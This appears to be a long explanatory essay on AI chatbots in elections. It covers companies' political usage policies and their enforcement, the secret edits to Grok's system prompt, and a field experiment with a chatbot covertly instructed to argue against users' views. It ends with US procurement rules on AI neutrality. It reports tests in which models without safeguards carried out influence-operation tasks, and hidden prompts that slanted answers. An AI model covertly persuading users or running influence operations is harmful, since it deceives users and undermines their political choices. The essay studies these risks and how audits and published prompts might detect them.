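The emphasis on scale goes back several years. According to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's earlier rules explicitly prohibited political uses such as writing fundraising emails. OpenAI reworded them after *The New York Times* contacted the company. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools but that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow".

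Anthropic has loosened its rules on political use. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited lobbying and any promotion of "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, it stopped Claude from helping a user write to her senator in favour of tariffs. In August 2025 the company announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it would drop this blanket ban because users had found it an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the policy prohibited deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of individual voters, but no longer prohibited advocacy.

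Anthropic's ban on targeting lasted just over a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old policy with the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. The new version no longer forbids "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this one allows what the old policy banned.

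The new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed about deception. It prohibits hiding who sponsors a political message, operating fake accounts or news outlets, and planting content of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will find it. The rule on planted content could directly affect what AI advisers tell voters. Without it, a campaign could have Claude write five fake local newspapers that all made the same claim about the tariffs, and a chatbot searching the web might repeat the claim as if five independent sources had confirmed it. Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have already used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

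Google and Meta have also focused on deception. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbids impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the purpose is to deceive. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3.1 models forbids disinformation and presenting the model's output as human work. Neither policy forbids campaigning as such. xAI put more emphasis on the user's freedom, promising in the January 2025 version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) to "maximize your control" over how you use its service, provided that you act legally and safely.

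### A thousand emails about buses

Suppose a campaign for a county ballot measure to fund new buses wants to email 1,000 voters. It gives a chatbot each voter's age, neighbourhood and party registration, and asks it to write the honest case for the measure that would appeal most to that voter. Each email names the campaign as its sender.

| Policy | Could the campaign have its emails? |
|---|---|
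| OpenAI, 2026 | No, even if a volunteer checks every email before sending it |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No, and it could not have a single email either |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Not if the chatbot tailors them to individual voters |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, as long as they are accurate and do not conceal that AI wrote them |
| Google, December 2024 | Probably, if they do not deceive anyone |
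| Meta (Llama 3.1), 2024 | Probably, if the campaign does not present them as human work |
| xAI, January 2025 | Probably, if they are legal |

Both current approaches have unclear boundaries. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", so a resident who wants one email for a dozen neighbours cannot be sure whether the ban applies. A charity's email to its members about the need for better buses does not support a candidate, party or ballot measure, but OpenAI's ban could cover the same email once the buses are on the ballot. Anthropic does not explain whether an email "conceals" its artificial origin if the campaign manager signs it and nobody mentions AI.

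The policies differ more over campaign chatbots. OpenAI forbids them, while Anthropic allows them if users are told at the start that they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation is the more persuasive format, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that warning people does little to protect them.

Anthropic's decision to allow targeting probably matters less for persuasion, given how little personalisation added. The better argument against tailored messages is that they are hard to check. The bus campaign could tell drivers that the measure will clear the roads and tell cyclists that it will take road space away from cars. Opponents would notice the contradiction if both claims appeared in one leaflet, but with 1,000 private emails they would have to collect enough of them to spot it. Anthropic could address this by requiring campaigns that use Claude to publish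 every version of a message, which it does not currently require.

### How companies enforce the rules

Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to scan for signs of a violation, and it has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes further measures from the last presidential election, such as auditing how businesses used Claude through the API and working with Amazon and Google, which sell access to Claude through their cloud services. OpenAI also investigates misuse and closes accounts, and since February 2024 it has published regular reports on the operations it finds.

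Outsiders have usually had little idea how well these bans work. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

Violations seem to be rare, which makes them harder to catch. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002%, or 20 in a million, contained requests that broke its election rules. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 19 of the 20 violations but also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

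A company therefore needs people to review the flags, or it will punish many innocent users. False flags matter more because, as Rijo also noticed, Anthropic now acts when it "suspects" a violation, whereas it used to act when it "learned" of one. That should let it stop a deceptive campaign sooner, but a false alarm could cut off a legitimate campaign's tools in the last week before an election. The new policy adds warnings and limits as penalties, which would make such mistakes less harmful if the company used them first.

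Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and help with legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. In an April 2026 test with 300 of each, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. A harder test used conversations of several messages to simulate influence operations, which manipulate opinion through fake personas or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

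The test measured how the model behaves in one simulated operation, so its 94% success rate does not show how well the whole system resists an operator who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would get through is slightly more than half. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic might close the account before the twelfth.

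Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With the usual safeguards, the models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Refusals are increasingly important because the models can now do much of the work.

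The tests don't cover deception that the model can't detect. If the bus campaign asks for 50 letters to the newspaper in the voices of 50 residents, Claude can't tell whether the residents exist and have agreed to sign. An operator could also write the letters with Claude and create the fake accounts with other software, so no single request would look suspicious.

The tests also don't show how many operations escape detection in practice. The 0.002% figure doesn't either, because it includes only the violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised. It also comes from a study of the consumer app, while a campaign that wanted to automate thousands of messages would more likely use the API. Finally, a high score means that a model follows its maker's current rules. Writing campaign content counted as appropriate in 2026, but the same response would have broken Anthropic's policy in 2024.

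### Are the bans worth having?

Anyone who wants to avoid these rules can download an open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

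The demonstration still relied partly on a big company, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations. But a well-funded group could collect its own conversations and train an open-weight model to do the choosing. Most campaigns would not need to, since they could hire a specialist firm. The Mozilla Foundation points out that some AI services already cater specifically to political campaigns, including one that calls itself an "ethical deepfake maker".

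Defenders of the bans can reply that a rule can be useful without stopping everybody. Training a model takes money and skill, and each obstacle makes some people give up. But the people who give up are often the least dangerous. A foreign intelligence agency will find another model, and a candidate for governor can pay for copywriters. A school board candidate who writes her own emails after work will probably obey OpenAI's rule and do without AI help. Lifting the ban might not help her, though, because larger campaigns have more data about voters and more staff to use it. There is little evidence about whether small campaigns lose more from the ban than they would from larger rivals using the same tools.

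The bans make most sense when they protect the AI adviser itself. If OpenAI refuses political advertisements, a campaign can still write its messages with an open-weight model such as Llama, but it can't use that model to reach ChatGPT's users. This rule is also easy to enforce, because advertisers have to submit their advertisements to OpenAI, whereas a ban on bulk emails requires the company to work out what people do with text after they copy it. Planted websites are harder to deal with, because even if Anthropic stops people from building them with Claude, ChatGPT might still cite fake newspapers that somebody wrote with another model. The best defence against them is for each company to be careful about which sources its adviser trusts.

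For campaign writing, banning deception seems better than banning large-scale use. A ban on deception leaves the school board candidate free to write her emails, and it addresses the concern most voters report about AI in politics. In a Rainey Center poll reported in Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 62% of voters were most concerned about "false or misleading content."

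But an honest campaign can spread falsehoods by accident. If each of the 1,000 emails about buses made five factual claims, and the model was as inaccurate as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was when told to use facts, about 1,900 of the 5,000 claims would be wrong. Newer models may do better, but volunteers won't check 5,000 claims. Anthropic's policy forbids misleading political information, so the campaign would be responsible for the errors. It would be more effective for Anthropic to instruct the model to be accurate whenever it writes political advocacy. A similar instruction sharply reduced GPT-4o's false claims, even when it was promoting conspiracy theories.

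### Should chatbots refuse election questions?

A company could go further and have its chatbot decline to discuss elections with anyone. The best argument for this is that chatbots make mistakes, and a wrong registration deadline can leave someone unable to vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races. The study found errors about both voting and candidates. Accuracy varied substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

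Refusing would protect voters from these errors but turn them away when they most wanted help. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, up from about 0.5% in the sample Anthropic had published in October. Most of these users wanted information, such as a candidate's position on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when it concerned a judicial race or a ballot measure.

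A refusal would do the most harm in those contests. Someone who can't ask a chatbot about a Senate race can read about it in dozens of newspapers, but if she can't ask about the bus measure, she may have little to go on except the two campaigns' emails. A company that refused to answer in order to avoid influencing the vote would therefore give the campaigns more influence over it.

Companies can refuse much less than this. For questions about deadlines and polling places, the chatbot can send people to an official source, as Claude did in 2024 with a link to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide. It can answer questions about candidates and measures, citing its sources, and decline only to tell users how to vote. In Anthropic's October sample, requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. Even people who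 make such requests would lose little, because a voter unsure about the bus measure could still find out what it would cost her, which routes it would pay for and who is funding each campaign.

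## Could an owner quietly steer its users' politics?

Usage policies restrict a company's customers but not the company itself, whose staff can rewrite the system prompt in minutes and whose owner may have strong political views.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025 an employee of xAI changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to users on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. For several hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok answered a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers. The new instruction applied to every conversation, whatever the user had asked about. xAI never published the instruction's wording, and said only that it "directed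 Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

People noticed quickly because Grok's replies on X are public. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested it with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that somebody must have hard-coded the response, because chatbots' answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. If Grok had raised the subject only in private chats with people who asked about South Africa, the behaviour might have continued for much longer.

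Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had bypassed its review process. The company promised to stop staff from editing the prompt without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts and a log of changes. The first published version included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

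xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports that Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval.

### The changes xAI made on purpose

Rogue employees do not explain the later changes in Grok's answers. *The New York Times* took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok repeatedly, each time using a system prompt from a different date. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the mid-May prompt, Grok declined to answer. In June,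 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. With the early July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

The July prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" (CBS News, *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*). xAI removed the wording about political incorrectness, then restored it on 15 July.

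Some changes to Grok's answers closely matched Musk's opinions. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

But the prompt had mixed effects. By 11 July, according to the *Times* analysis quoted by FlowingData (2025), Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the slant came from the prompt rather than the underlying model.

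Musk did much of this in the open. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he and xAI were using Grok's politics to advertise it. Anyone who picks Grok for that reason has at least been warned. An owner who kept quiet and told the chatbot to be subtle would be harder to catch, and a field experiment has now tested how much such an owner could sway users.

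### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot app, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the app. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

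In the stealth group, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to use only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject was relevant. For example, a supporter of UBI who asked how automation might affect her job might have received an otherwise ordinary answer that mentioned that a basic income would be expensive. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, participants in one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

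Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about work or money.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a plausible range from zero to 0.07. The single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

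### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across universal basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the stealth group had come across the topic by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching that level without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

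An owner trying to change users' minds when they discussed an issue would have had fewer chances on immigration or abortion than on the economy. About 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04%, or one in 2,500, for abortion.

Low exposure explains only part of the result, however. Among those who completed the final survey, the stealth instruction raised the share who had read at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on each of them was about twice the overall figure:

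0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those expected to give it the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This may be because the chatbot said too little about UBI, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt one.

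The stealth effect also seems to have faded. It was 0.10 SD among participants who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, although this comparison was unplanned and these people may differ from the rest. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation and then cancelled a planned follow-up, so the tenfold gap compares an immediate effect with one that had probably partly faded. If the overt effect shrank as much in a month as Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain, or four times the overall stealth effect.

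### Is overt persuasion the greater danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people overtly to have a meaningful effect, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Their results support this for any single conversation. But total influence also depends on how many people have the conversation, and a company cannot make anyone listen to an argument about UBI. By the figures above, nearly one user in ten would have to listen to one before overt persuasion moved average opinion as far as the stealth instruction did.

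There is only mild evidence of a backlash. People in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less inclined to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The payments could have kept some of them from leaving, but an owner who cared enough about an issue might accept a loss of that size.

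A bigger problem is that the experiment compared two extremes. The overt chatbot discussed UBI at length and made its aim obvious, while the stealth chatbot did neither. A company's chatbot could also discuss a subject at length because the user asked about it, yet hide its aim. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in a pilot study on the same app. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to give a balanced account or to argue that social media is good for mental health. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, half as much as the overt conversation about UBI. Three weeks later 0.10 SD remained, and after nine weeks almost nothing did. They did not preregister the pilot, but it is closer than the main experiment to a user asking an AI adviser how tariffs have affected the country.

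A chatbot can influence people who come to it for information even without secret instructions. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models to take positions on policies from a large survey of voters. Many that looked moderate on average took strong positions that cancelled out, such as liberal ones on healthcare and conservative ones on policing. The researchers then asked 1,500 Americans about four policies each. For a random selection of these policies, participants had to talk for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had taken a strong position on the topic, without being told that it had. Two-thirds of their messages were requests for information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position.

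Participants were 5 percentage points more likely to end up on the chatbot's side of a question if they had talked to it. The difference was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police, and it was no smaller among people who followed politics closely. These effects fall between the 1-point and 21-point effects in the UBI experiment. They don't prove that the chatbots misled anyone. Participants who answered without a chatbot typically spent 16 seconds on a question, so some of the movement may reflect learning something true. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured opinions only once, straight afterwards. But if people tend to move towards whatever position a model takes, an owner who changed that position would shift its users' opinions.

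People who ask for political advice are therefore the most exposed, and Anthropic's figures suggest that few do. But some of those who ask trust the answers a great deal. The New Republic describes a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. For the contests at the bottom of the ballot, she may have had no other source to check the answer against.

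Small effects matter more in close elections. If 44% of voters used one chatbot (ChatGPT's share of US adults) and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.9 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point. This is close to a worst case, because the true effect may be zero, the 1-point estimate comes from an issue on which opinions are weakly held, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement in a high-profile election. They compare the size of their stealth effect to that of campaign advertisements, although opponents can see an advertisement and reply to it.

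An owner could also steer on many topics at once. Of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled in late September 2026, 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, compared with 0.51% for elections and voting. A general lean to the left or right could therefore appear in about 11 times as many conversations as one confined to the election. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders would also have far more chances to detect a general lean. That is true of crude steering, but many companies' chatbots already appear to lean one way, and a small additional lean could be mistaken for part of that existing lean.

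The effects of years of use are harder to assess. There was no clear sign in the weekly surveys that the stealth effect grew, and if the effect of each nudge fades, an owner would probably have to keep nudging to maintain a shift in users' views. This fits the view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI will more often reinforce people's political habits than cause lasting changes in public opinion. Eight weeks of surveys cannot show what happens to someone who first hears of an issue from a chatbot and never reads about it elsewhere.

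### Slant without added sentences

A suspicious reader could spot the remarks about UBI that the stealth chatbot added. An owner could instead change which facts come first or which sources the chatbot uses, and no single sentence would look out of place.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, gives some idea of what slant in emphasis can look like. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The difference depended more on ideology than on party, because Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies to the right and the most liberal ones' to the left. A reader on either side who looked up only politicians she admired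 would get a more partisan account from Grokipedia than from Wikipedia. Other AI systems also use such reference works, so an owner's choices could affect rival chatbots' answers.

The choice of sources can matter as much as the wording. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and posts or pages from X in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web search.

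These percentages exaggerate the slant that most users would meet, because a model with only a faint preference for one party will pick that party nearly every time if it has to choose. They also leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's were refusals. Both consumer apps declined to answer the question at all. The results show how hard it is to infer an owner's intentions from a model's behaviour. GPT was even more one-sided than Grok, although OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective.

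Opposite leanings like these would also polarise voters if people picked the chatbot that agreed with them. Few Americans seem to do so yet, but openly partisan marketing could change that.

### Would publishing the instructions help?

Publishing system prompts is the easiest remedy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, xAI and Anthropic published theirs, while OpenAI and Google did not for their leading systems. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and had promised to log changes, but this did not cover the API. The programmer Simon Willison also found that the published text omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools.

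A dated log of changes is more useful than the current text alone because outsiders can rerun old versions, as the *Times* did with Grok, and see how each edit changed the answers. It also makes it harder for a company to secretly add an instruction before an election and remove it afterwards.

But a log helps only if it is complete. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that line in the prompts xAI had published. He recommended that the company update its public record automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use, instead of relying on staff to copy it across. Begeek reports that Convovo's researchers later noticed that some requests to Grok contained additional instructions the user could not see.

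Even a complete record of prompts would not show other ways of steering. After the incident in February 2025, xAI removed the instruction that protected Musk and Trump, but tests in April found that Grok had not gone back to naming them as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that further training or some other control may explain the change in Grok's answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose those controls too.

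Slant can also appear without anyone ordering it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder notes that Grok's official prompt included an instruction to seek sources representing all sides and did not mention consulting Musk. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". Reading the old prompt would not have revealed the problem, but its publication helped show that the prompt was not the cause.

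A useful log would therefore also cover the instructions companies give raters in post-training and any rules about which websites the chatbot should trust. Companies will object that this reveals their methods to rivals and helps outsiders manipulate the system. They could limit the log to changes that concern politics, but they would then have to decide which changes do.

If xAI had enforced its review process, one employee could not have changed Grok's prompt on his own in February or May 2025, but the process would not have prevented the July changes, which the company wanted. Requiring a second person's approval restrains an owner only if that person can refuse without losing their job. A company could give that role to an outside body, or require staff to publish the reason for each political instruction and the name of the executive who approved it. Urgent changes might go live first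 and be reviewed the next day, since a company sometimes needs to act fast, as OpenAI did when it edited ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night to curb the flattery.

Velez and colleagues prefer independent audits, which can detect a change in the answers whatever caused it. An audit would easily have caught their own instruction. When they tested it on 100 real opening messages, the chatbot raised UBI in 30 conversations when told to argue for it and in 23 when told to argue against it. An auditor who sent the same messages every week would have noticed the jump, if some of the messages touched on jobs or money.

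The auditor would have had more trouble working out the instruction's purpose. The chatbot argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, depending on their earlier opinions, and an empty test account contains none. An owner could likewise steer only undecided voters in one state. To catch that, auditors would need answers from real people's accounts, which the Center for Information Technology Policy used to measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

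## Can a government require AI to be politically neutral?

Companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as a fair answer and how much of their design to publish. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), to influence both decisions through government purchasing. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models built according to two principles.

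The first requirement is "truth-seeking". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

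The order applies to the AI that federal agencies buy, not to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It says the government should be "hesitant" about regulating how commercially sold models work. But when Trump signed it, he encouraged "all American companies" to join the government in rejecting "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

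The second principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. It forbids only intentional judgements, so a model that picked up an unintended left-wing lean from its training data would not break it. A civil servant can still ask for and get a speech defending diversity programmes. A vendor can even slant its model on purpose if it does so openly, because the order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On this reading, the principle is closer to a disclosure rule than to a ban. In July 2025, for example, Grok's published system prompt instructed it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and xAI could argue that any user was able to read that instruction.

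The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an analyst at the housing department asks an AI model why black families are less likely to own their homes. An accurate answer would mention that federal officials once refused to insure mortgages in many black neighbourhoods. But the order's description of DEI lists "systemic racism" among its objectionable concepts, so an official could regard that sentence as either accurate history or dogma. The order does not define freedom from such dogmas, and Brookings, a think tank, asks what it is supposed to mean in practice.

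### From the order to the contract

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director, Vought (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

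Most of the guidance concerns paperwork. Every vendor of a language model must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of the kinds of output the vendor's filters block and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic measures even-handedness. Agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

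The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, then tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect, because it omitted the exception for judgements that users prompt or can see. Read literally, it could have stopped a vendor from supplying a model that wrote a partisan speech on request. It also let the government test models against its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the vendor. A second draft, in June, was stricter still about the vendor's duty, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

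Vendors objected to the terms. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that the terms were vague and that a model which produces probabilistic answers can't guarantee perfect accuracy (Yam News, 2026). It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts". Many vendors also resell models they did not build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition as saying that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

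The companies got much of what they wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a final clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 without the ban on partisan judgements.

| Text | What it requires on political content |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same ban without the exception, but vendors need only make "commercial efforts" to comply |
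| GSA draft, June 2026 | Vendors must ensure compliance, whatever effort that takes |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with no ban on partisan judgements |

The government still kept considerable power. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor must help pay for removing the system, but GSA has capped the vendor's share at 25% of the value of the affected order.

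GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it in November to the standing contracts through which many agencies buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a separate memo of 20 October in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and gives contracting staff template wording that they may adapt to the risk of each purchase. The memo came seven months after the budget office's deadline for agencies to update their policies. The main contract terms were only weeks old in December 2026, so it is too early to tell how agencies will use their power to suspend or terminate.

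### Did the chatbots change?

OpenAI published its test for political bias in October 2025, less than three months after Trump signed the order, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported good scores on their own measures. The timing suggests the companies may have been responding to the order, but they also had customers to reassure, and OpenAI had already called for objectivity in its Model Spec before the order. Grok's shift to the right in early July 2025 also came before the order, so the order can't have caused it.

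A *Washington Post* test, summarised by Yam News, suggests that any change was limited. A year after the order, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive topics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning case. Without the same test on models from before July 2025, we can't tell whether the lean had shrunk. But the result shows that companies could keep selling to the government for a year while their models leaned left by at least one reasonable measure.

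The order may have little effect on consumers, because a vendor can give its government product a separate system prompt and leave the public version unchanged, much as xAI sold businesses a more neutral Grok than the one on X. It could still affect consumers if companies complied through post-training, because the government and the public often use the same underlying model. The order's wording encourages that approach by referring to how vendors develop their models as well as to what the models produce.

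### Should the government be able to choose?

One argument for the order is that a government has to decide what it wants from the tools it buys, and taxpayers of every party pay for them. A benefits office would be right to reject a chatbot that lectured claimants about politics, just as it would discipline a clerk who did. The failures the order cites were also real inaccuracies, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers.

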